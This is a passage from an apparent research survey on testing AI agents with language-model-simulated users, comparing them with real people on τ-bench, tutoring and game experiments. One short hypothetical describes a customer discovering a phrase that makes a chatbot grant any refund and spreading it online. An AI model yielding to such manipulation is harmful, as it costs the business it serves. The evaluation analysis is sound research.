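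This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the set-up made some disagreement likely. Each ranking contained only four simulators, and most of the conversations had no real user's judgment of whether they succeeded. Bernard and Balog instead calculated success from a formula based on the conversation's length, its last actions, and the user's patience and attitude. Patience and attitude affected the formula but not the simulated user's actions, so two simulators could behave identically and still have different success rates.

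Dou and colleagues' results, which include ratings from real people, support the same conclusion. In maths tutoring, a language-model judge found it hardest to tell the simulated user from a person when the simulation included a description of the person's writing style and typical message length. This version's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with people's ratings, across combinations of assistant and difficulty. A version with a description of how the person interacted, such as how often they asked for clarification, was easier for the judge to recognise, but its ratings had a higher correlation with people's, at 0.77.

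A simulated student can get spelling and punctuation wrong and still be useful for testing a tutor if they have little effect on how well the tutor does. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static. A model that leaves out the static is less realistic, but it can still predict scores perfectly if the static doesn't affect them. For the same reason, a tester can't assume that a simulated customer who makes convincing typos will also abandon a chatbot when a real customer would.

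A simulator can also rate conversations well without producing them well. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), specially trained simulators matched people's ratings in Dou and colleagues' data better than simulators that relied on a prompt. But this was a one-step test, because the simulators were given the real conversation up to each turn.

### When personas amount to a different population

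One theoretical result seems to promise that personas can replace people without any check on their accuracy. Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, considers a developer's method for improving a product, which repeatedly submits a version and receives a score. Kang proves that replacing people with personas is equivalent to changing the test population, as if the company had moved the test from New York to Jakarta, if and only if two conditions hold:

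1. The method sees only the overall score, not individual responses.
2. The score depends only on the version submitted, not on who made it, how they made it or what they submitted before.

The conclusion is much weaker than it sounds. Personas who loved everything that people hate would satisfy both conditions, so the conclusion doesn't imply that personas and people would give similar scores, or even prefer the same version. Kang states that the scores need not match, and argues that comparing them with human scores therefore can't test the claim. That is correct for the claim as defined, but a company releasing its agent in New York wants to know more than that its test resembles one in another city.

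The first condition often fails in agent testing. Kang shows why this matters with two panels of two voters, each scored only on whether its votes differ. In the first panel, each voter says yes to version 0 with probability 10% and to version 1 with probability 40%. In the second panel, the probabilities are 90% and 60%. In both panels, the voters disagree 18% of the time about version 0 and 48% about version 1, so nobody can tell the panels apart from the scores alone, though anyone who sees the individual votes soon can. Developers who read failed transcripts and fix what they find use individual responses, as does RL training that updates an agent after each conversation.

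The second condition is more plausible when a company records what users do, such as whether they click, than when it asks them for ratings. People may rate the same advice differently if they know that an AI wrote it. Learning can also break the condition. If customers who met last month's careless version have become suspicious, this month's score depends partly on last month's version. Kang's set-up avoids this by drawing a new panel for every score. Learning within a single conversation is not a problem, because it is part of the score.

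Kang concedes that the equivalence may look almost tautological, but argues that it is useful because it replaces a vague debate about realism with two conditions that testers can check. This is a fair defence, and testers should check them. But both conditions concern how the test is run, so meeting them is not evidence that the personas resemble real people.

Kang also calculates how many personas a test needs in order to tell two versions apart. In simplified form:

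L ≥ (4σ² / Δ²) × ln(1/δ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual ratings, Δ is the difference between the versions' average ratings, and δ is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong version. Halving Δ quadruples the number of personas required. Kang applied a version of this formula to a tool that improves advertisements, in which each persona rated an image from 1 to 5. Across eight products, the required number of personas ranged from 46 to 1,303 and averaged 469. The tool's developers had used 200, which was enough for only three of the eight products.

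These numbers of personas ensure that the tester finds the version the personas prefer, but adding more cannot correct a difference between their preferences and people's. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, give the example of a question that 40% of people, but 60% of simulated people, would answer yes to. With six simulated answers, the margin of error is wide enough to include the true 40%, but with eighteen or more, the estimate looks precise even though it is wrong.

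One proposed method uses questions with known human answers to find how many simulated answers a tester can collect before the margin of error becomes misleadingly narrow. This gives an estimate of how many real respondents would provide as much information as the model. For opinion questions, the best of eight models, GPT-4o, was equivalent to about 58 people. For predicting pupils' answers to maths questions, all eight were equivalent to about 20 or fewer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a developer who runs 1,303 personas still has to check whether they provide as much information as a few dozen customers.

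## Simulated users compared with real users in agent tests

The most direct way to check simulated users is to have the same agent do the same tasks with them and with real people. Two teams published such comparisons in 2026, both using τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a language model plays the customer and a program checks the final state of the database.

### Scripts and checks in τ-bench

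τ-bench has 165 tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The customer receives a script that the agent never sees. In one that Seshadri and colleagues reproduce, the customer has just placed an order for more than $1,160 but has only $1,131 of credit left on their card. They first ask the agent to split the payment between two cards. If that is impossible, they ask whether they can cancel the most expensive item, and then whether switching everything to the cheapest options would bring the total down far enough. As a last resort they cancel the order.

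If the customer skips a step in the script or gives up early, the database ends in the wrong state and the agent fails the program's check, even if the agent did everything the customer asked.

### 451 people in the customer's place

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 American adults online to play the customer, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks and rated the agent afterwards. The team then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

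They compared each model with people on four kinds of behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and how early, how the customer asks for or offers clarification, and how the customer reacts to errors. Each is an average of simple counts, such as the share of messages that contain a word like "please". If M is the model's figure and H is people's, the score for one count is:

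score = 100 × 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people, which gives a score of 7. The score depends only on the ratio between the two rates, so a model that does something in 2% of messages when people do it in 1% scores 67, the same as one that does it in 80% when people do it in 40%.

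The fifth measure is outcome calibration, meaning how closely the agent's success rate with simulated users matches its rate with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, according to the agent's average success across all the simulators, and calculated an expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ_b (share of tasks at level b) × | simulated success rate at b − human success rate at b |

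Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. An agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones with simulated users, and on 80% and 40% with people. The overall success rate is 60% in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.10 because the rates differ by 10 percentage points on each half.

The sixth measure is how closely the model's ratings of the agent agree with people's. The User-Sim Index is the plain average of all six on a scale from 0 to 100, with calibration counted as 100 × (1 − ECE). The table's row for people shows how well the groups of participants matched each other.

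| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87 | 98 | 88 | 94 | 97 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 87 | 75 | 88 | 74 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 89 | 68 | 77 | 74 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47 | 77 | 73 | 88 | 72 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 67 | 49 | 45 | 75 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
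| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26 | 71 | 51 | 49 | 73 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 33 | 72 | 47 | 45 | 73 | 0.139 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. OpenAI's models improved from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four small models trained to imitate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

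The index is a poor guide to which simulator will give the right success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error of all 31 models but came 28th on the index, while GPT-5.1 came fourth with one of the largest calibration errors. Calibration has little influence on the ranking because it varies less than behaviour does. Between the best and worst calibrated of 29 of the 31 models, calibration changes the index by less than two points, whereas reaction to errors alone changes it by more than seven. For a developer who wants to forecast a success rate, the calibration column is more useful than the total.

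The calibration errors are also less worrying than the index suggests. The groups of participants differed from each other by 0.081, partly by chance, and several models' errors were close to that. The comparison slightly favors the models, because each model's figures are averaged over three runs and so vary less by chance than those of a single group of people.

### Easier customers

Two pairs of conversations from the study illustrate the counts. In the first, the customer wants to return an air purifier and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code. The human participant types "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, answers in full sentences and volunteers that it doesn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finishes in three turns and the person in eight. In the second, the agent pulls up the wrong flight reservation. The person twice replies "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o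 apologises and tells the agent to add three bags to a booking for a different trip.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in "easy mode" by giving all the information early, staying polite and tolerating mistakes. The agent succeeded less often with the four specialised models than with people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following a complicated script.

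This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. If cooperative behaviour were the main cause, simulators that behave more like people should generally be better calibrated, but the table shows no such pattern. Zhou and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors. Across 50 tasks, the share of its messages with polite words fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

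The database check often disagreed with the participants. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Neither verdict is clearly right, because a participant can't see the database and may believe that a refund went through when it didn't, while the check may fail an agent for a solution that would have satisfied a real customer. Having a language model judge the conversations doesn't resolve the disagreement. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, by about half the length of the scale, but was slightly stricter about whether the task was done.

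### Newer simulators

The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the 31 were GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reused 483 of the human conversations to test later models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. When these simulators had no persona, a language-model judge could nearly always tell them from people. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Claude Opus 5 matched human conversations on 80.6% of behavioural comparisons. This can't be compared with DeepSeek-V3.1's score of 76.0, which comes from a different index. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

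Better personas can make a simulated customer very hard to distinguish from a real one. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) used an automated search to write personas that resemble people in features like those Zhou and colleagues counted. Sixteen judges rated customers with these personas as human 80.4% of the time, real people 80.0% of the time, and the default simulator 46.5% of the time.

Kantharuban and Mueller found, however, that methods ranked differently on how human they seemed than on how well they reproduced the agent's successes and failures. The searched personas did best on one measure of natural behaviour, but that measure used the same features that the search had optimised. Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, which turns a recorded conversation into instructions for the simulator, came closer to the agent's real success rates than other persona methods. The two researchers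 have an interest in that result, but it agrees with the pattern in the 31 models.

The behavioural scores also depend on the test. DeepSeek-V3.1 without a persona averaged 57 on the four kinds of behaviour in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* and 73 in Zhou and colleagues' study. Both studies used the same human conversations, but the agents and versions of τ-bench differed. A developer therefore can't assume that a simulator chosen from a published ranking will be as realistic with a new agent.

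### Difficulty, dialect and country

Seshadri and colleagues first measured how much the choice of simulator changes an agent's success rate. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two companies could therefore test the same agent on τ-bench and report scores nine points apart only because they used different simulated customers.

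They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person did four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, the team ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then took three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five.

The agent's overall success rate on these tasks was 50.0% with simulated users and 45.2% with Americans. The errors were much larger at particular simulated success rates, but they partly cancelled out in the overall rates. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and in only 39.0% on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. The calibration error was 15.1 percentage points.

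The result for the hardest tasks exaggerates the problem, because the team selected tasks by their simulated results. An agent that succeeds with simulated users 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and when the simulated rate is 0%, the rate with real users can only be equal or higher. The shortfall at 60% is harder to attribute to this selection, because the rate with real users could have been higher or lower.

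Results also differed between groups. The table compares participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The difference between the two American groups was statistically significant, even after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI, but the differences between countries were not. The difference between the American groups was largest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. Seshadri and colleagues recruited white speakers of the standard dialect and Black speakers of the other, so they can't tell whether dialect itself caused the difference.

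Small samples inflate all the calibration errors in the table. Forty people doing four tasks each provide about 27 conversations per level, so even a perfect simulator would show an error of seven or eight points by chance. The gap between the American groups remains when all ages are combined, which roughly triples the sample. The error is then 11.7 points for speakers of the standard dialect and 20.3 for the others.

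Simple changes to the simulator's prompt reduced its calibration error for some groups but increased it for others. Simulated users were polite in 39.2% of their messages, about twice as often as real users. Telling the simulator to be less polite lowered the error for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but raised it for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai lowered the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi raised it for Kenyans by 8.6 points.

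### Whether the ranking of agents survives

Neither study shows whether simulated users rank agents in the right order, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, but only with simulated users. They found that the order of the simulators stayed mostly the same, which doesn't show whether the simulators rank agents correctly. They recommend comparing agents in simulation and then checking the order by having people do a smaller set of the tasks.

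Simulated users may rank agents in the wrong order. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) tests coding agents with a simulated user who reveals requirements over a long session. When Claude Opus 4.7 played the user, GPT-5.5 was the best of four agents, completing 25.3% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 22.7%. When GPT-5.5 played the user, Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 30.7% to 24.0%. The gaps are small enough that chance may explain the change, and without human users the test can't show which order was right. GPT-5.5 revealed its requirements over more turns, which may have favored agents that are good at asking for them.

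Dou and colleagues' comparison of nine assistants is still the closest thing to a direct test. Across 27 combinations of assistant and difficulty level or document type, ratings from a simulated user without a profile had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.61 in maths tutoring and 0.55 in writing. Adding a profile of the user raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. But the researchers drew each profile, including how much the student understood and how long their messages were, from the real conversation that the simulation was meant to reproduce, and a developer testing a new product has no such conversation.

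Their data also show why a ranking needs many people. In 35.3% of cases where two participants worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, only one reached the right answer. A simulated user that gets a different result from one person may therefore be no worse a match than a second person would be.

### How much of people's variety simulators cover

An agent can do well with typical users and fail with unusual ones, so testers also need to know which kinds a simulator leaves out. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with people who had used AI assistants for their own purposes. They took 5,000 recorded conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted the goal of each, and had every simulator pursue the same goals.

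A language model then described the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they made requests, responded and gave background. The researchers sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each one. Their main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are identical. It rises when a simulator omits things that real users do or adds things that they don't.

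| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| UserLM-8b, a small model trained on real users' messages | 0.349 | 0.411 |

The gaps are large, though these figures don't translate into a percentage of human variety covered. In coding, even the best simulator was about nine times as far from real users as other real users were. UserLM-8b did best in writing, though its training data overlapped with the conversations in the test. Larger models did better only in some model families. Many simulators resembled each other more than they resembled people, so running several does not guarantee more variety.

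The clusters showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro, when simulating users in coding conversations, reproduced those who ask for alternatives, reject a proposed solution or point out errors. It rarely produced the terse, businesslike users who just give orders, and it invented enthusiastic ones who greet the assistant and thank it warmly. Some of the measured gap may come from the assistants. The real users had talked to older assistants than the simulated users did, and people may behave differently with a better one.

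*Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* found that simulated patients were most reliable for groups whose answers were alike and least reliable for groups whose answers varied, the groups a readability test most needs to cover.

### Simulated students

A tutor has to find out what a student has misunderstood, so a simulated student needs to make realistic mistakes. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using nearly 2,000 online chats between human maths tutors and middle-school students. At each point in a chat, a model wrote the student's next message, and the researchers compared it with what the student had written.

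| Simulated student | Same type of message | Right or wrong when the student was | Same mistake, when the student made one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to act like a student | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of this student's behaviour in the chat | 51% | 68% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real chats | 68% | 58% | 5% |

The prompted models gave too many correct answers. This improved their results in the second column, because most of the students' answers were correct too, but it would make a tutor look more effective than it is. The small trained model behaved more like a student in most other respects, although its messages were too short, averaging 2.3 words compared with the students' 4.1. Its simulated students were also much more alike than the real ones.

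Matching a particular student's exact mistake is a harsh standard. Two real students with the same history might well make different mistakes, and a tester only needs mistakes of the right kinds in roughly the right proportions. The 2% and 5% figures therefore don't prove that the models would be useless for testing a tutor. The excess of correct answers is a more serious fault because it distorts those proportions. Scarlatos and colleagues didn't test an AI tutor. Every prediction started from the real chat, so their results measure one-step accuracy and don't show how a whole simulated lesson would go.

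### People who play a part

Most of the human evidence comes from people who, like the simulator, were playing a role. Participants in both τ-bench studies were paid to pretend they wanted a refund or a different flight, so a critic could object that their conversations are no better a standard than the simulator's.

The objection is reasonable for success rates. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged who was at fault. The agent alone was responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with people. The user alone was responsible for 40.0% of the failures with simulated users and 62.2% of those with people. If these shares hold for all the failures, the agent was at least partly to blame in roughly 20% of conversations with Americans and 26% of those with simulated users, a difference that could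 be due to chance. The lower success rate with people may therefore come entirely from mistakes by the participants. Real customers make mistakes too, but participants can also misread the script that tells them what to ask for.

Role-play probably also makes people calmer than they would be with their own money at stake. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), a study of medical conversations between chatbots and online participants, notes that low stakes may have dampened emotional responses. If the same is true of people role-playing τ-bench customers, real customers are even less like the polite simulated ones than those participants were. Confusion about the script makes the agent's job harder, while indifference to the outcome makes it easier, so the 63.6% success rate in Zhou and colleagues' study could be too high or too low as an estimate for real customers.

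How researchers clean their data can matter too. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 discard conversations in which participants played their part badly. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected six of the 40 that one of the researchers would have kept. They also told GPT-5 to consider whether the survey answers looked human or AI-generated, so the filter may have removed some of the people who most resembled a simulator.

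Researchers can make the role less artificial. The human study in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, which also compared agents trained on different simulated users, gave participants the facts of their case gradually during the conversation, with optional suggestions for what to do next. Participants therefore couldn't paste in the whole script at once. However, because the interface controls when each fact appears, the design can't measure when people would choose to reveal it.

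In some fields, actors are the best available standard for judging simulated users. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares language models that play patients with actors who play patients for medical training, because privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain.

The objection is weaker against the findings on behaviour. People and models received the same kind of script and talked to the same agent, so having a script can't alone explain why the models wrote longer and politer messages. Mehri and colleagues' data, which don't involve role-play, also show terse people and effusive simulators. For the success rate, the best standard is a company's own customers, as in DoorDash's comparison of escalation rates in simulated and live conversations, but only an agent that is already safe enough to release can be tested that way.

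## Predictions when the game, the people or the agent change

A developer who can't yet let customers use an agent has to rely on a model of how people behaved somewhere else, such as in a laboratory game or with a human clerk. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in a model's data and those in which a tester uses the model. If h is the history of an interaction so far and a is the person's next move, two things can change:

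P(h), how often each history occurs

P(a | h), how people respond to a given history

In the weekly customer example, only P(h) changed, because overcharging became more common but the customer still responded to it the same way. More of the old data can help with such a change if the model takes prices into account. More old data can't help if P(a | h) changes, because people then respond differently to the same events.

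In agent tests, distribution shift can come from a change in the game, people's attitudes to machines, their adaptation to a particular agent, or the simulation itself. Training an agent on the model can increase this shift.

### New payoffs, lengths and information

Fitted models can still predict behavior after modest changes to a game. Nay and Vorobeychik's model forecast average cooperation reasonably well in versions of the prisoner's dilemma it had not been fitted to, and virtual players have predicted how people respond to previously untried rules for sharing money.

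But even when a formula includes payoffs, data from one game may not be enough to tell how much they matter. Suppose a tester doubles the stakes in the matching pennies example, where the belief learner picks R with 89% probability after a loss. In EWA, this doubles the gap between the two attractions, so the probability rises to 99%. *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) describes a version of the reinforcement rule whose starting propensities are proportional to the game's average payoff. Doubling the payoffs then doubles every propensity and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The two rules could fit play at the original stakes equally well, so the tester would need data from games with other stakes to tell which is right.

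The size of a model's error can also depend on the payoffs. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Q-learning algorithms and found that the algorithms cooperated less, particularly when cooperation was risky. A tester who compared the two only in a game where cooperation was safe would underestimate the difference in riskier games.

People cooperate more when a game is likely to continue, but language models don't always do the same. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites experiments in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly reacted to the chance of another round. The newer models in Zheng and colleagues' comparison did react, though less than people. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) examined the same kind of change with a fixed panel of LLM personas. The panel could pass coarse checks on its overall behaviour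 but gave only imprecise estimates of the response to a different chance of continuing.

Letting the players talk can change behaviour more than any of this. Anwar and Georgalos had people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. People cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't communicate and in 84% when they could chat with the model once before the first round. A model that perfectly predicted cooperation without communication would have underestimated cooperation with chat by 35 percentage points. EWA has no variable for what the players say to each other, so an LLM persona is the more promising choice for predicting the effect of this change.

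### People facing a machine

Most of the game data behind fitted models come from people playing people. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested what happens when the partner is an AI that behaves like a person. In their Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first gets nothing. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same role had done, so only the description of the partner differed. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, later repeated two of the games in Japan. The table shows how often people cooperated:

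| Game | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

In the Trust game, 83% of the American second players predicted that the AI would cooperate, compared with 79% for a human partner. They still took advantage of the AI more often, and they felt guilty about exploiting people but not machines. In Stag Hunt, a game where defecting on a cooperative partner would have cost them money, they cooperated about as much with the AI (80%) as with people (86%).

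Only P(a | h) changes here. EWA and similar rules use only moves and payoffs, which were the same for both partners, so they would predict the same behaviour towards both. A tester could correct for the difference, but a correction estimated in the United States would be too large for Japan, at least in the Trust game. It might also be out of date, because all of these experiments were run before most people had used a chatbot.

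The effect can last through a long game. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a person or a learning program, and misled half of them about which it was. People who believed they were playing a program cooperated about ten percentage points less. The belief had no detectable effect on the first move but had one in rounds two and three, whatever the partner had done. Checking only the first move would therefore have missed the effect. Telling people they would do better by treating the program like a human made no difference.

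How experimenters describe the opponent also affects how people play. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people bid in 30 rounds for a prize of 100 points. Both bidders pay their final bid but only the higher bidder wins, so a bidder who has fallen behind has a reason to keep going, even past 100. With the actual opponent held constant, being told that it was or might be a person raised the median price by 6.7 points, and being told that it might be an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8. Being told only that it was "an AI" had no detectable effect. The European Union's AI Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but companies can choose how to describe it. A tester would therefore need human data collected with the same description the company uses.

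One of the AI bidders was an imitation network, trained by behaviour cloning on the bids of 206 human pairs. Replacing one person with it lowered the median price by 9.3 points, apart from any effect of the description. Two people sometimes reached a truce, taking turns to win at low prices. Both bidders finished with a profit in 14.9% of human pairs, compared with 5.1% of pairs that included either AI. Only 28 of the training pairs had managed this, which Ferraz and Houf consider too few for the network to learn from. A simulated player can therefore lack a behaviour uncommon in its data but valuable to both sides.

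People may cooperate with modern language models at least as much as they do with other people. Anwar and Georgalos found that when players could chat before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, though the difference was barely significant and not detectable in the last three games. Players also seemed to use different strategies with the AI. With a human partner, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and accounted for 40% of players. Nobody seemed to use tit-for-tat with the AI, and 40% cooperated with it unconditionally, compared with 15% with a human.

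A model fitted to the human pairs could therefore forecast average cooperation with the AI fairly well but still predict retaliation that wouldn't happen. The evidence is limited, though, because GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so people had few occasions to retaliate. They might be much less patient with an agent that defected more often.

People's expectations can also be wrong. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, asked 72 students to guess two-thirds of the average guess in a group of three. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who guessed 0 against the models expected them to reason well or to cooperate, but both models actually guessed 50. The experiment used models that were already old when it ran in April 2024, and the students learned the results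 only at the end. People who have seen what such models do may guess differently, so even data on people facing machines can go out of date.

Shachat and Swarthout fitted reinforcement and EWA models to human pairs, then had new people play against the fitted models in two games where a player does best by being unpredictable. In most comparisons, people chose each action about as often against the models as against other people. These games give players little chance to exploit a partner's kindness, which may be why the result differs from those in the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma.

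### People who adapt to the agent

Even a model fitted to people's dealings with machines might fail for a new machine, by the following argument:

1. A model's parameters come from people's behaviour towards the opponents in its data.
2. That behaviour was partly a response to how those opponents acted.
3. The tested agent acts differently.
4. People who deal with the agent often enough work out how it acts and change their behaviour to suit.
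5. The parameters therefore stop describing people once they know the agent.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made much the same argument against using past data to forecast how people would respond to new government policies.

The fourth premise has good experimental support. In *Humans versus computer algorithms in repeated mixed strategy games*, Spiliopoulos (2008) had people play 100 rounds against each of three programs designed to exploit common human habits. One program exploited the habit of repeating a move after winning and switching after losing, and people largely gave up that habit when they played against it. The later journal article, *Strategic adaptation of humans playing computer algorithms in a repeated constant-sum game*, reports that people changed both how often they chose each move and how they responded to recent rounds, which is what a learning rule's parameters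 are supposed to describe.

People also try to influence an agent that learns. In *Rage against the machines*, Duersch, Kolb and colleagues had people play online against programs that followed standard learning rules, without telling them which rule each program used. Many players used "strategic teaching", choosing moves for their effect on the program's later behaviour. Players exploited every type of program except one that imitated successful play.

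Outside the laboratory, customers can also tell each other what works. Suppose one customer in 1,000 would find a phrase that makes a chatbot grant any refund. If simulated customers are just as likely to find it, a test with 400 conversations has only a 33% chance of including it. After release, one customer could teach the phrase to thousands by posting it online.

### How far a model of learning helps

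The argument is much stronger against a fixed model than against a model of learning. EWA's parameters describe how people learn, not which action they prefer, so when the agent acts differently, the simulated player's choices change too. People can therefore adapt to the agent without making the model wrong, as long as they keep learning the same way. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines* (2023) gives some evidence that adaptation can be regular enough to model. When people and learning machines adjusted to each other in simple games, they converged on outcomes that game theory predicts.

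But the way people learn may depend on the opponent. Gutierrez and colleagues' memory model, for example, needed very different rates of forgetting for different computer defences. In Spiliopoulos's experiment, EWA models overfitted when they were fitted to each person separately, and simple habits such as repeating a winning move predicted new choices at least as well.

In Shachat and Swarthout's experiment, the fitted models detected exploitable patterns in people's play more readily than people do, but responded too weakly to earn much from them. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people began to exploit a computer only when it strayed more than 15% from the balanced strategy, and many then switched completely to the best response. An EWA player would therefore tend to react too much to an agent's small weaknesses and too little to its large ones. Shachat and Swarthout found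 this mismatch only by having the models play against people, since it didn't show up in games between people or in simulations of the models.

The weak responses may also explain why people's choices changed so little in that experiment. Spiliopoulos's programs penalised habits, so people had more reason to drop them. An agent built to win a negotiation is probably more like those programs.

Standard EWA also can't represent strategic teaching, because it scores actions by what they earned, or would have earned, in the same round. In an invented example, an agent sells a buyer ten items, one per round, each worth 100 to the buyer. It asks for 80, but if the buyer refuses once, it asks for 60 from then on. A buyer who accepts every time gains 200 in total. One who refuses only the first offer gains nothing in that round but 40 in each of the other nine, or 360 in total. EWA always scores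 a refusal at 0 and a purchase at 20 or more, so an EWA buyer would refuse only by chance. A test with EWA buyers could therefore show revenue of 800, when customers who had worked out the agent's pricing rule would pay 540. In 2002, Camerer, Ho and Chong extended EWA to include players who anticipate how others learn, but a tester would need data to estimate how many customers do this.

A model of learning is most useful when customers meet the agent only a few times, learn mainly from their own results, and the agent behaves similarly to the opponents in the data. A tester can check how well the model predicts play against a new opponent by fitting it to people's play against several programs, then predicting their play against one left out of the fitting.

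### Simulated people who change with the agent

A simulated customer's age, habits and politics may change depending on which agent answers, whereas a real customer's stay the same. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that plays "a 30-year-old man" with one of two health coaches. The model may fill in the missing details by playing a serious athlete if the coach talks about exercise in technical terms, or someone less active if the coach speaks more generally. The two coaches then talk to different simulated people, although the tester gave the model the same persona. Lin and colleagues call this user drift.

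The simulated score of an agent A is an average over the types of person x that the model might play:

simulated score of A = Σₓ P(x | persona, A) × (the rating a person of type x gives A)

In a randomised experiment with real people, the mix of types is the same for every agent, apart from chance. With a language model, it can depend on A. The following invented ratings show how this can create a difference between two equally good coaches:

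| | Technical coach | General coach |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model plays an athlete | 80% | 40% |
| Rating from an athlete | 6 | 6 |
| Rating from anyone else | 8 | 8 |
| Average simulated rating | 6.4 | 7.2 |

Drift is an error specific to each agent, so it doesn't cancel when a tester compares two agents using the same personas.

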